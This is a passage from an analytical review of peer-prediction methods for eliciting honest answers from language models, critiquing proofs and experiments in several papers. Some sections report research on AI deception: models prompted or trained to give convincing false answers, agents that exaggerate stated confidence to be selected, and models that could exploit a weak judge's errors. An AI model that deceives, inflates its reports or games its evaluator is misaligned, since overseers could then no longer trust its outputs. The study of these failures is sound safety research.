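R1-Distill receives the highest payment although it labels only four answers correctly, while the other two label five each. With only eight tasks, luck strongly affects the payment. The payment is guaranteed to be non-negative only in expectation and when strategies are consistent, although Chen and colleagues describe it as always non-negative.

### Online mirror descent

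The learning rule is online mirror descent. In each round, it picks the new policy π that maximises

η · ⟨∇u(π_t), π⟩ − D(π, π_t)

Here ∇u(π_t) is the gradient, which lists how fast the expected payment u rises with each probability in the current policy. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. D is a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and η is the step size. Mirror descent allows a whole class of penalties called Bregman divergences. Chen and colleagues use the KL divergence, for which the solution is

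π_{t+1}(v) ∝ π_t(v) · exp(η · ∂u/∂π_t(v))

This is the exponential weights rule with the slope of the payment in place of the reward. If p is the probability of the label "correct", the update adds η · du/dp to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Chen and colleagues extract each model's initial probabilities once, which takes about ten minutes per 1,000 questions. The updates then change only those probabilities, leaving the models unchanged, and finish in under 20 seconds for a whole question set.

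### What Chen and colleagues state

By Lemma 1, truthful reporting maximises a discriminator's expected payment whatever the others do, provided there are at least two discriminators and four tasks. The lemma keeps Kong's assumptions of similar tasks, consistent strategies and, for the strict version of the result, an informative peer. Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth, because the models process their inputs separately. Models with similar training can still make the same mistakes, but the incentive result doesn't require independent errors.

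Theorem 2 concerns regret. It assumes that the slopes of the payoffs never exceed some bound M, and that near a truthful reference policy π*, each payoff is a concave function of the player's own policy. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The theorem gives

Regret(T) ≤ (√2/(√2 − 1)) · M · √(2K · D(π*, π₁) · T)

for K tasks and an initial policy π₁. Since this grows like √T, the learning is no-regret. The step size is √(2D(π*, π₁)/(M² · 2^l)) between rounds 2^l and 2^(l+1), so it falls by a factor of √2 whenever the number of rounds doubles. Setting it requires knowing the divergence from the truthful policy, which a developer would not normally know.

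According to Theorem 3, if each discriminator uses mirror descent with step sizes that shrink like 1/t^p, for some p between ½ and 1, the joint policy converges with probability one to "the unique Nash equilibrium" of the game. This range of p makes the steps add up to infinity, so the policies can travel any distance, while keeping the sum of their squares finite, which limits errors from overshooting. The experiments instead used a constant step size of 0.1.

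Chen and colleagues justify local concavity by restricting policies to a neighbourhood of the truthful one. In practice, they suggest starting with a model fine-tuned to be truthful and limiting how far each update can move it. But they present their method as training-free and test it on ordinary models, so nothing ensures that the policies start in that neighbourhood.

### Monotone games

The proof of Theorem 3 follows an approach from *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018), a paper on mirror descent with several learners. It relies on the game being monotone. This means that for any two joint policies π and π′,

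Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢuᵢ(π) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(π′), πᵢ − πᵢ′⟩ ≤ 0

where ∇ᵢuᵢ is the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to its own policy. Roughly, as the players move in some direction, their incentive to go further in that direction weakens. The game is strictly monotone if the sum is below zero whenever the two policies differ, and strongly monotone if it is at most −μ‖π − π′‖² for some positive μ.

A strictly monotone game has at most one Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no player's payoff rises in the direction of any other policy. If π and π′ were different equilibria, adding these conditions would make the sum in the definition zero or positive, which strict monotonicity rules out.

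Learning doesn't always converge in the last iterate, even in monotone games. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) notes that many results cover only the time average of play. *On the Variational Interpretation of Mirror Play in Monotone Games* (2024) obtains convergence of the time average for a continuous-time version of mirror descent, and exponentially fast convergence when the game is strongly monotone.

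Chen and colleagues' proof adds up the divergences between the truthful policies and the current ones. If E_t is this total after t rounds, the proof aims to show that

E_{t+1} ≤ E_t − μη_t‖π_t − π*‖² + Cη_t²

The middle term pulls the policies towards truth, and the last one limits the overshoot. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the standard Robbins–Siegmund lemma implies that the distance from π* shrinks to zero. The argument depends on the pull towards truth, which Chen and colleagues derive from concavity and strict monotonicity.

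### The payment is convex

The calculations from here to the experimental results are not in the paper. They use Kong's formula for the expected payment and Chen and colleagues' update rule.

Let xᵢ be the probability that discriminator i reports "correct" after the signal "correct", plus the probability that it reports "incorrect" after the signal "incorrect", minus 1. Truthful reporting gives xᵢ = 1, inversion gives −1, and ignoring the signal gives 0. The expected payment is

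uᵢ = c · xᵢ² · Σⱼ xⱼ² · Dᵢⱼ²

where the sum runs over the peers, Dᵢⱼ is the determinant of the joint probabilities of the two signals, and c depends only on the number of tasks (144 for two halves of four).

The payment is an upward-opening parabola in xᵢ, so it is convex everywhere, and local concavity fails in every neighbourhood of truthful reporting. Halfway between truth and an uninformative strategy, a discriminator earns a quarter of the truthful payment, whereas a concave payment would give at least half. Closer to truth, at xᵢ = 0.95, the payment is 90.25% of the maximum, but concavity between 0.9 and 1 would require at least 90.5%.

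Any other payment that gives nothing for uninformative reports and rewards truthful and inverted reports equally also cannot be concave over the full range, because it must drop to zero midway between two equal peaks. Aznag and colleagues showed that alternatives to the determinant payment exist for batches of six or more tasks, but they have this shape too.

The proof also has a problem whatever the payment's shape. It shows that the gradient of a single concave function is monotone and then treats the whole game as strictly monotone. But a game can fail to be monotone even if every payoff is concave in the player's own policy. In the earlier example of two engineers choosing a file format, each engineer's payoff is linear in that engineer's own probability, and so is concave. If they pick format A with probabilities p and q, the sum in the definition of monotonicity is 6(p − p′)(q − q′).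 This is positive whenever both probabilities move in the same direction, which is why the game has two stable equilibria.

Joint inversion, any mixture of truth and inversion, and reports that ignore the signals are also equilibria, as they are with two discriminators. The "unique" equilibrium of Theorem 3 can therefore be unique only near the truthful policy.

### Where gradient learning goes

Despite the gap in the proof, a version of the conclusion is true. Let a be the probability of reporting "correct" after the signal "correct", and b the probability of doing so after the signal "incorrect", so that xᵢ = a − b. One round of mirror descent with exact expected payments adds

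2ηc · xᵢ · Σⱼ xⱼ² · Dᵢⱼ²

to the log-odds of a and subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of b. If xᵢ is positive, a rises and b falls, so xᵢ grows in every round. As long as all the options start with some probability, at least one peer has correlated signals and uses them, and the step sizes add up to infinity, xᵢ approaches 1. From any start below zero it approaches −1 in the same way, and at exactly zero it never moves.

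The direction in which a discriminator moves depends only on the sign of its own xᵢ, and its peers affect only how fast it moves. In contrast, among the learners that Feng and colleagues studied under correlated agreement, each agent's incentive to be truthful depends on whether its partner is truthful.

In this example, three discriminators are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the generator is right half the time, so every Dᵢⱼ is 0.09. They use the experiments' step size of 0.1 and eight tasks. The table gives the probability that a discriminator reports its signal unchanged when all three start with the same probability.

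| Start | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 60% | 61% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 39% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0% |

Discriminators that start at 60% need about 60 rounds to reach 90%, because the pull grows with the cube of xᵢ when all three move together. Ten rounds would have little effect unless the discriminators were already fairly truthful.

This calculation also repairs the proof of Theorem 3. In the inequality for E_t, the pull towards truth equals 2c · xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) · Σⱼ xⱼ²Dᵢⱼ² for each discriminator. It is positive whenever xᵢ is between 0 and 1, and it is large enough for the rest of the proof because no discriminator's xᵢ moves back towards zero. So if every discriminator starts with xᵢ above zero and has an informative peer, the policies converge to truth. This argument does not use concavity or monotonicity. If payments are estimated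 from a few sampled reports, an unlucky sample could push a discriminator's xᵢ below zero early on, so convergence to truth would no longer be certain.

A pretrained model that uses the word "correct" in its ordinary sense should start well above zero, so joint inversion may be unlikely in practice. But even one inverted discriminator would make the majority vote less accurate. In the example, the vote is right 89.6% of the time if all three discriminators are truthful, 70.4% if one inverts and 10.4% if all do. Each discriminator's expected payment is 2.33 per batch in all of these cases.

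### When each question has its own probability

The analysis so far assumes that each discriminator uses one rule to turn signals into reports. Lemma 1 needs this assumption, and Chen and colleagues defend it by saying that the discriminators have no task-specific information to adapt to. But their update rule adjusts a separate probability for every question and answer, and every round uses the same questions. A discriminator can therefore learn to report "correct" for question 3 and "incorrect" for question 7, whatever its original signals were.

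The incentives in this game are different. Let p_ik be the probability that discriminator i labels the answer to question k "correct". For a half with m questions, the expected determinant for discriminators i and j is

Δᵢⱼ = Σ_{k<l} (p_ik − p_il)(p_jk − p_jl)

This is m² times the covariance of their probabilities, which measures whether they rate the same answers above their own averages. The expected payment multiplies the covariances from the two halves, so each discriminator gains by rating answers as its peers do.

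For a question k in one half, a round of mirror descent changes the log-odds of p_ik by

η · Σⱼ m · (p_jk − p̄ⱼ) · Δᵢⱼ

where p̄ⱼ is peer j's average probability in that half and Δᵢⱼ now comes from the other half. If two discriminators tend to agree on the other half, each moves towards the other's view on this one. The discriminator's own opinion of question k does not appear in the formula. It matters only as the starting point.

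Suppose Qwen gives a correct answer a 90% probability of being correct. Both peers give it 20%, compared with an average of 60% for the four answers in that half. If Δᵢⱼ is 2 for each peer, one round changes Qwen's log-odds by 0.1 × 2 × 4 × (−0.4) × 2 = −0.64, which lowers its probability from 90% to 83%. If nothing else changed, the probability would fall to 41% after four rounds, and Qwen would wrongly judge the answer incorrect, as its peers do. The same pull toward its peers corrects Qwen when it is wrong and they are right.

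The comparison with an average can also produce errors that no discriminator would make alone. If both peers give three answers a 95% probability of being correct and a fourth 75%, their average is 90%. The comparison then pushes the fourth answer towards "incorrect", even though both peers rate it as probably correct.

Learning in this game can end at many labellings. Eight questions allow 256 ways to assign the two labels, and 196 of these use both labels in each half. If all three discriminators adopt the same one of these 196, none can gain by changing alone. The reward is highest when each half has two answers with each label. A discriminator then earns 32 per batch, compared with 2.33 for truthful reporting in the earlier example. If all the answers in one half are right, accurate labels earn nothing.

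### Results on question sets

Chen and colleagues tested the game on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), on MMLU, and on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They compared it with four ways of choosing answers without peer rewards, including the consensus game. In each case, all three models answered and a majority vote decided the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

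| Question set | Best single discriminator, no game | Discriminators' majority, no game | Best of the four baselines | Majority after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 84.2 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 9.2 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The game scored 9.0 points higher than the best baseline on ARC-Challenge and 10.8 points higher on MMLU. But all the baselines used a majority vote, and Qwen alone as a discriminator beat every baseline on the first three sets. The game's gains over Qwen alone were 1.4 points on ARC-Easy, 4.1 on ARC-Challenge and 8.0 on MMLU.

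The GPQA score of 22.5% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, though with 448 questions the difference could be chance. Without the game, the discriminators' majority vote scored 9.2%, which is so low that something other than ignorance must explain it, and Chen and colleagues don't say what. The rise from 9.2% to 22.5% is therefore weak evidence that the game produced knowledge of graduate-level science.

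They also point out that the 87.0% on ARC-Challenge far exceeds the scores of two much larger models, LLaMA-65B (56.0%) and PaLM (53.0%). Most of that lead comes from using newer models, since Qwen already scored 82.9% before the game began.

Increasing the batch size from 4 to 15 questions made little difference, though performance declined slightly on every set except ARC-Easy. Chen and colleagues suggest the decline occurs because larger batches contain more varied questions, which fit the assumption of similar tasks less well.

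### Truth-telling or adopting the peers' views

The scores of the individual discriminators show more clearly what the game does.

| Discriminator | ARC-Challenge before | ARC-Challenge after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 82.9 | 85.0 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| R1-Distill | 57.2 | 86.2 | 42.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 59.8 | 86.0 | 46.2 | 68.7 |

If a discriminator's signal is its judgment before the game, a truthful discriminator keeps reporting that judgment, and R1-Distill would still score 57.2% on ARC-Challenge after any number of rounds. It reached 86.2%, so it must have changed its judgment on at least 29% of the questions. On this definition of the signal, the game improved R1-Distill's accuracy by leading it to give reports that are not truthful in Lemma 1's sense.

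Chen and colleagues call this "cross-agent learning", in which each model learns to align with the truthful, high-confidence signals of its peers. That description fits the per-question update, and it also explains why three models with very different starting scores finish within about a point of each other. (They say that Qwen began as the weakest discriminator and became the most accurate, but their own figures show it starting as the strongest on three of the four sets and never finishing first.)

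They also suggest that the payments draw out the models' latent abilities, so that the initial labels were untruthful and the final ones reflect knowledge already in the models. This is hard to reconcile with the method, which updates probabilities extracted before the first round. Any knowledge that didn't affect those probabilities cannot influence the result.

Adopting peers' views could still be a good way to combine judgments. A majority vote gives every label equal weight, but an update based on probabilities lets one confident discriminator outweigh two unsure ones. This could explain why the panel's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 87.0% on ARC-Challenge. Averaging the three probabilities would have a similar effect without a game, but Chen and colleagues do not include that comparison.

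In the printed batch, Qwen and R1-Distill label all eight answers "correct" after the game, and so does the majority. Six of the eight answers are right, so the majority's score rises from five to six, the same score a panel would get by approving everything. The majority had rightly rejected the answer to question 7 before the game but accepted it afterwards. The discriminators also earn nothing for these final labels, because every pair of them includes one that always gives the same label.

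One batch can't show how often this happens, and identical labels may hide differences in the underlying probabilities. But if the discriminators approve every answer, their accuracy equals the generator's, which the published tables do not give. That figure would show how much of the improvement comes from telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Peer scores without learning

Other researchers have used peer scores on language models without changing any reports. Liu's 2026 conference paper *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tests a scoring rule under which each judge predicts how the others will vote. Four language models judged 871 code review items. Every version of the rule was about one point less accurate than a plain majority vote, and a smaller test on 150 questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge showed the same pattern. The scores did improve the confidence estimates,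 lowering a standard measure of calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to similar training data, which leads the models to make the same mistakes.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* uses peer prediction to decide which sources a summary should rely on. It breaks a draft into claims, determines each source's position on every claim, and scores the sources by how informative their agreement is. It then drops the unreliable sources and rewrites the summary. Since the sources' positions stay fixed, a source cannot raise its score by copying the others during the process.

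*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that under its own peer payment, honest answers form an equilibrium whose payoff is at least as high as that of any other equilibrium. Like the corresponding result for Kong's payment, this does not establish which equilibrium learning will reach.

### Checking some answers

Occasional checks against the truth would change the learning problem. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that report their confidence in their own contributions to a coordinator, which uses only the contributions with the highest reported confidence. Agents benefit from being selected, so they may exaggerate, and the Brier score alone does not prevent this. With a score weight of 1, an honest agent that raises its report by 0.06 to get past the cutoff increases its expected penalty by only 0.06² = 0.0036,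 so any larger benefit makes the exaggeration worthwhile.

In their tests, language models that were told about such rewards raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding the Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed it.

One remedy they test subtracts the benefit of being selected and pays a Brier score on a random sample of checked outcomes. If the coordinator checks each outcome with probability ε, it divides the score by ε. The expected payment then doesn't depend on ε, but individual payments vary more when checks are rarer. Their full mechanism also charges each agent for the value that others lose when it is selected. Whatever the other agents report, an agent that believes q but reports r then loses at least η(r − q)² compared with reporting q, where η is the weight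 of the score.

When a tool listed the expected payment for each possible report, the average gap between report and belief was 0.325 under the Brier score without compensation. The gap fell to 0.007 with compensation and 0.014 with the full mechanism.

The compensated score satisfies the condition for Chen and colleagues' proof. Apart from a constant, its expected value is −η(r − q)², which is strictly concave and does not depend on the other agents, so the game is strongly monotone. Gradient learning with suitable step sizes then reaches the truthful report from any starting point.

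Adding a few checks to the peer elicitation game would help less, because its payment is convex. In the example with three discriminators, suppose each also earns an expected bonus of w times the share of its reports that are accurate. For any positive w, joint inversion is no longer an equilibrium, since a discriminator that switches to truthful reports keeps its peer payment and earns a larger bonus. But gradient learning changes the policy in small steps, and the first step away from inversion lowers the peer payment. Learners that have settled on inversion therefore stay there unless w exceeds about 15.6, which is nearly seven times the whole peer payment.

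Checks can work with a much smaller bonus near the start. If all three discriminators begin slightly on the wrong side, at xᵢ = −0.2, a bonus of 0.13 is enough to turn them towards the truth.

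## Peer prediction as a reward for training and testing language models

Learning in Chen and colleagues' game means adjusting a table of probabilities for two labels, but chatbots answer in paragraphs, and training them means changing their weights. A reward for matching labels doesn't work for paragraphs, because two correct answers rarely use the same words. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen instead measure how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. They use this measure to test models and to train one.

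### The log-probability score

Several participant models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert although it may be much weaker than the participants, then helps to score them:

1. A program picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
2. The expert receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer to it.
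3. The program computes the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive word fragments.
4. The program computes this probability again with all the source's answers removed from the prompt.

The source's score for this pair is

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

where A_s is the source's answer and A_t is the target's. The score is positive if the source's answer makes the target's answer more probable. Each participant's total adds up its scores over all targets and experts.

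Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia. Before reading any answer, the expert assigns a 20% probability to the target answering Canberra, 70% to Sydney and 10% to anything else. The source's answer changes these probabilities as follows.

| Source's answer | Chance that target says Canberra | Score if it does | Chance that target says Sydney | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
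| Canberra | 60% | log(60/20) = 1.10 | 35% | log(35/70) = −0.69 |
| Sydney | 10% | log(10/20) = −0.69 | 84% | log(84/70) = 0.18 |

If the expert's probabilities are right and the source believes the answer is Canberra, its expected reward is 0.38 for saying Canberra and −0.38 for saying Sydney. If the source mistakenly believes the answer is Sydney, its expected reward is 0.05 for saying Sydney and −0.51 for saying Canberra. These averages include the small chance that the target gives some other answer. In both cases, reporting the answer the source believes has the higher expected reward, even when that answer is wrong.

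A source can also score well without agreeing with the target. In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Somebody who understands why it is 4 can see why others will say 3, but somebody who believes it is 3 is unlikely to foresee the answer 4. However, if only one participant has a piece of information, revealing it doesn't help predict anyone else's answer, so that participant isn't rewarded for revealing it. The researchers suggest a large and varied group as a remedy, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

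The published algorithm also pairs each participant with itself, a pairing that the incentive proof leaves out. An answer predicts itself very well, so this extra term is largest for answers to which the expert assigns low probability. In the example, if the expert assigns probability 1 to seeing the same answer again, the extra term is 1.61 for Canberra and 0.36 for Sydney. With only two participants, a participant that believes the answer is Sydney would then earn more by saying Canberra. The term matters less in larger groups and is easy to remove.

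### What the incentive theorems assume

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning one joint probability distribution over everyone's private answers. Under this assumption, honest answers and honest predictions form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium for players with private information), with rewards at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The result holds for any number of experts, and the designer does not need to know the prior.

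The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score for one target equals the mutual information between their answers, which is 0.16 in the example. Altering an answer without adding information can't increase its mutual information with anything else, a standard result called the data processing inequality. A participant therefore can't raise its average score by distorting its answer.

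As under Kong's payment, uninformative equilibria give zero reward, and inverted equilibria give the same reward as the truthful one if the experts learn the swapped names. Inversion is harder when an expert interprets English in the ordinary way, but the expert's prompt includes earlier answers that could reveal a consistent code.

A shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data, so Theorem 2 lets priors differ. It assumes that participants' and experts' priors are drawn independently from one distribution and do not differ too much. With enough participants and experts, lying gains at most a small amount ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem applies to a variant of the score that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

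"Enough" can be a very large number. One term in the theorem's condition is

(16L₀/ε²) · log(L₀/ε² + 1/δ)

where L₀ bounds how far two priors can differ, as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If that ratio can reach ten, L₀ is 2.3. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the term is then about 20,000, and even an ε of 0.1 is large compared with the average honest score of 0.16 in the example. Most of the experiments used one expert and between two and 16 participants, so the theorem gives them no useful guarantee.

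### What "local optimality" means for training

Qiu and colleagues write that using the payments as a training signal turns incentive compatibility into "the local optimality of honest policies". Like any equilibrium result, this applies once training has reached an honest policy, and doesn't show that training will reach one.

The paper also states that models have an incentive to "converge upon honest and informative policies", but neither theorem includes a learning rule, and the paper neither proves convergence nor estimates the size of the truthful equilibrium's basin of attraction. Honesty is locally optimal only if the expert's predictions are right. An expert with 135 million parameters can't give the true probabilities of paragraphs written by a model 60 times its size, so a model with an honest policy might raise its score by departing from it to exploit the expert's mistakes.

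### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from datasets such as MMLU, MATH and ARC. Qiu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as free-form questions, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

One experiment tested resistance to deception by giving copies of one model different prompts. Some copies had to answer informatively, and others had to give false but extremely convincing answers. A further step removed any admission that an answer was false. The participants were copies of Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B, which have 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also judged answers directly by rating each one from 1 to 10.

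The researchers then measured how well each kind of score predicted whether an answer was honest. The direct judge's ratings did worse than random guessing when participants were 5 to 20 times as large as the judge. Peer prediction still worked when participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. It generally improved as this gap widened, and it also improved with more participants.

Qiu and colleagues explain this trend by comparing the expert to a juror. A strong juror can largely work out the target's answer alone, so the source's testimony changes little, whereas a weak juror relies on the testimony, so an honest source helps more and a deceptive one does more damage. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a similar preliminary result with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters. Deceptive solutions by GPT-5 fooled the judge when it assessed them directly, but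 they received lower scores than honest ones when scored by a difference in log-probabilities.

The trend isn't consistent, though. In another test, the researchers counted how often the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy. With the tiny SmolLM-360M as expert, this happened on 79% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-3B as expert, it happened on only 44%, which is worse than chance. Qwen2.5-7B was a good expert for models of its own size or somewhat smaller, with the honest copy scoring higher on 74% to 81% of questions. The choice of expert therefore seems to matter as much as the size gap. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some outside knowledge in practice.

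Two more tests addressed the worry that prompted copies of one model are too artificial. One test used a mix of models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The other used MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive. The trend with size was similar in both.

The results are weaker when more participants are deceptive. With four Llama-3.1-8B participants and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive participant generally raised its own score if it alone switched to honesty. This comparison shows whether a participant has an incentive to be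 honest, but a developer who ranks different models needs honest models to outscore deceptive ones.

Honesty is also easier to detect than correctness. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
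| Direct judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, right answers tended to receive lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones, and the 7-billion-parameter direct judge had the best result in the table. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, but this does not explain a negative correlation. Averaging by subject gives a higher correlation between score and accuracy, 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

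### Retraining a deceptive model

For the training test, Qiu and colleagues first made a model with eight billion parameters deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. To try to reverse this, they used peer prediction to score answers from a pool of participants, with SmolLM-135M as the only expert. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, which gave 120,000 pairs. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method that changes the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely.

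The original model answered 50.8% of questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after different amounts of deceptive training, and after 6,400 steps of repair.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Most of the recovery came in the first 1,600 steps, and more training added little. Repair with ratings from a direct judge worked less well, even when the judge was a Mistral model about 50 times as large as the peer prediction expert.

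This is good evidence that a very weak expert can provide a useful reward. It is weaker evidence about equilibria, because only one model was learning. The pairs of answers were fixed in advance, and neither the expert nor the other participants responded to the training. The model also recovered abilities that it had shown before the deceptive training. Peer prediction training had little effect on ordinary models, so the experiment isn't evidence that the reward makes an already honest model more accurate.

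### Information shared with a reference answer

Other researchers use mutual information to grade text when no correct answer exists. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) grades reviews of scientific papers with a method called GEM. Its score is the same log-probability difference, with a review by another person as the target. A language model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing doesn't count as shared information. One version also gives the predicting model the paper's abstract, so that repeating it adds little to a review's score.

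GEM's theorem compares two reviewers, one of whom produces a noisier version of the other's reviews. If the language model's predictions are within ε of the true probabilities, then with enough papers the noisier reviewer's average score is at most ε higher than the other's. The theorem is about ranking reviewers, and GEM proves nothing about equilibria or learning.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) replaces the log-probabilities with the simpler question of whether two texts have the same source. A response scores well if a model links it to another response to the same task but not to a response to an unrelated task. This score, TVD-MI, works with models whose probabilities aren't available, and is bounded, so one extreme probability cannot dominate an average. According to the paper, the score measures information shared with peers, "not correctness".

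*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers. It tests whether scores rise after changes that add no content, such as appending empty sentences or making every claim more extreme. It also tests whether scores fall after changes that remove information, such as deleting every other sentence. The paper introduces its own variant of TVD-MI, which splits the reference text into separate statements.

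| Method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Losses of information that did not lower it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| TVD-MI by statement | 0 | 3 |
| Direct judges, four models | 18–26 | 4–10 |

The direct judges nevertheless agreed best with human ratings. On summaries, GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.21 for the statement version of TVD-MI and 0.14 for GEM. A developer may therefore prefer a direct judge for ranking finished texts, but manipulation is a greater concern when the score is used to train a model.

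Xu and colleagues also explain why the data processing inequality doesn't fully protect such scores from manipulation. The inequality applies to the true mutual information, but a program can only estimate this with a model. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, a manipulation can raise the expected score by up to 2ε. This error bound must hold for every manipulated text, including strange ones that the model handles badly, and training may lead to those texts. Their tests used a fixed list of manipulations, so they don't show how well the scores would resist manipulation during training.

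### Training a group on its own final answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, train several models at once. The models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each with access to the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. For each earlier answer, a program computes r, the amount by which that answer raises the log-probability of the reference. The model that gave the answer then trains on it with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)).

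This formula gives uninformative answers more weight. An answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues argue that the larger update moves a model towards the group's answer. But training a model on its own text makes that text more likely, so the update as written most strongly reinforces the answers that agree least with the group's. It therefore does not reward informative reports, and incentive theorems from peer prediction do not apply to it.

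Average accuracy for three models with one to two billion parameters still rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. The models had trained on these same problems, but without the answers.

The paper does have a convergence theorem, but it concerns a simplified model of learning. Each language model has an ability sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the group's reference answer has a quality v. The equations are

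dsᵢ/dt = α(1 − sᵢ) · max(v − sᵢ, 0)

dv/dt = β(1 − v) · maxᵢ sᵢ

for positive constants α and β. These equations assume that a model improves whenever the reference is better than it is, and that the reference never gets worse. If any model starts above zero, v approaches 1, and so does every model's ability. The theorem thus predicts perfect accuracy, whereas the measured gains were small and levelled off within five passes through the data.

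### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use mutual predictability within a single model. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of claims "true" or "false" without human help. It looks for labels that maximise

α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label for claim xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, which should happen when the labels follow one concept that it has already learned.

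Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to one arithmetic problem "true". This also discourages inverted labels, which would mark several wrong answers to the same problem as "true". As stated, however, the rule still allows every claim to be labelled "false". When the task is to choose the better of two responses, reversing every choice is also consistent, and only the model's prior understanding of "better" can rule that out.

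Checking every possible labelling is infeasible. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the objective and sometimes keeps changes that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues do not prove that this finds the best labels or that the best labels are true. They also make no claim about equilibrium, since the method has no players with separate payoffs.

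Llama 3 models trained on these labels did as well on TruthfulQA and on checking school mathematics as models trained on correct labels. The method was 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

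The method fails when the model doesn't already associate the intended concept with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Accuracy was no better than chance.

Later researchers have questioned how much the elaborate search contributes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler alternatives on the same datasets. In one, a model labels examples, relabels them using its earlier labels as a guide, and repeats. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this often produces labels about as accurate as the original method's with much less computation. They also built harder datasets, including some in which another feature of the text stands out more to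 the model than truth does. No technique they tried performed reliably well on these datasets.

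## What happens when the models share errors

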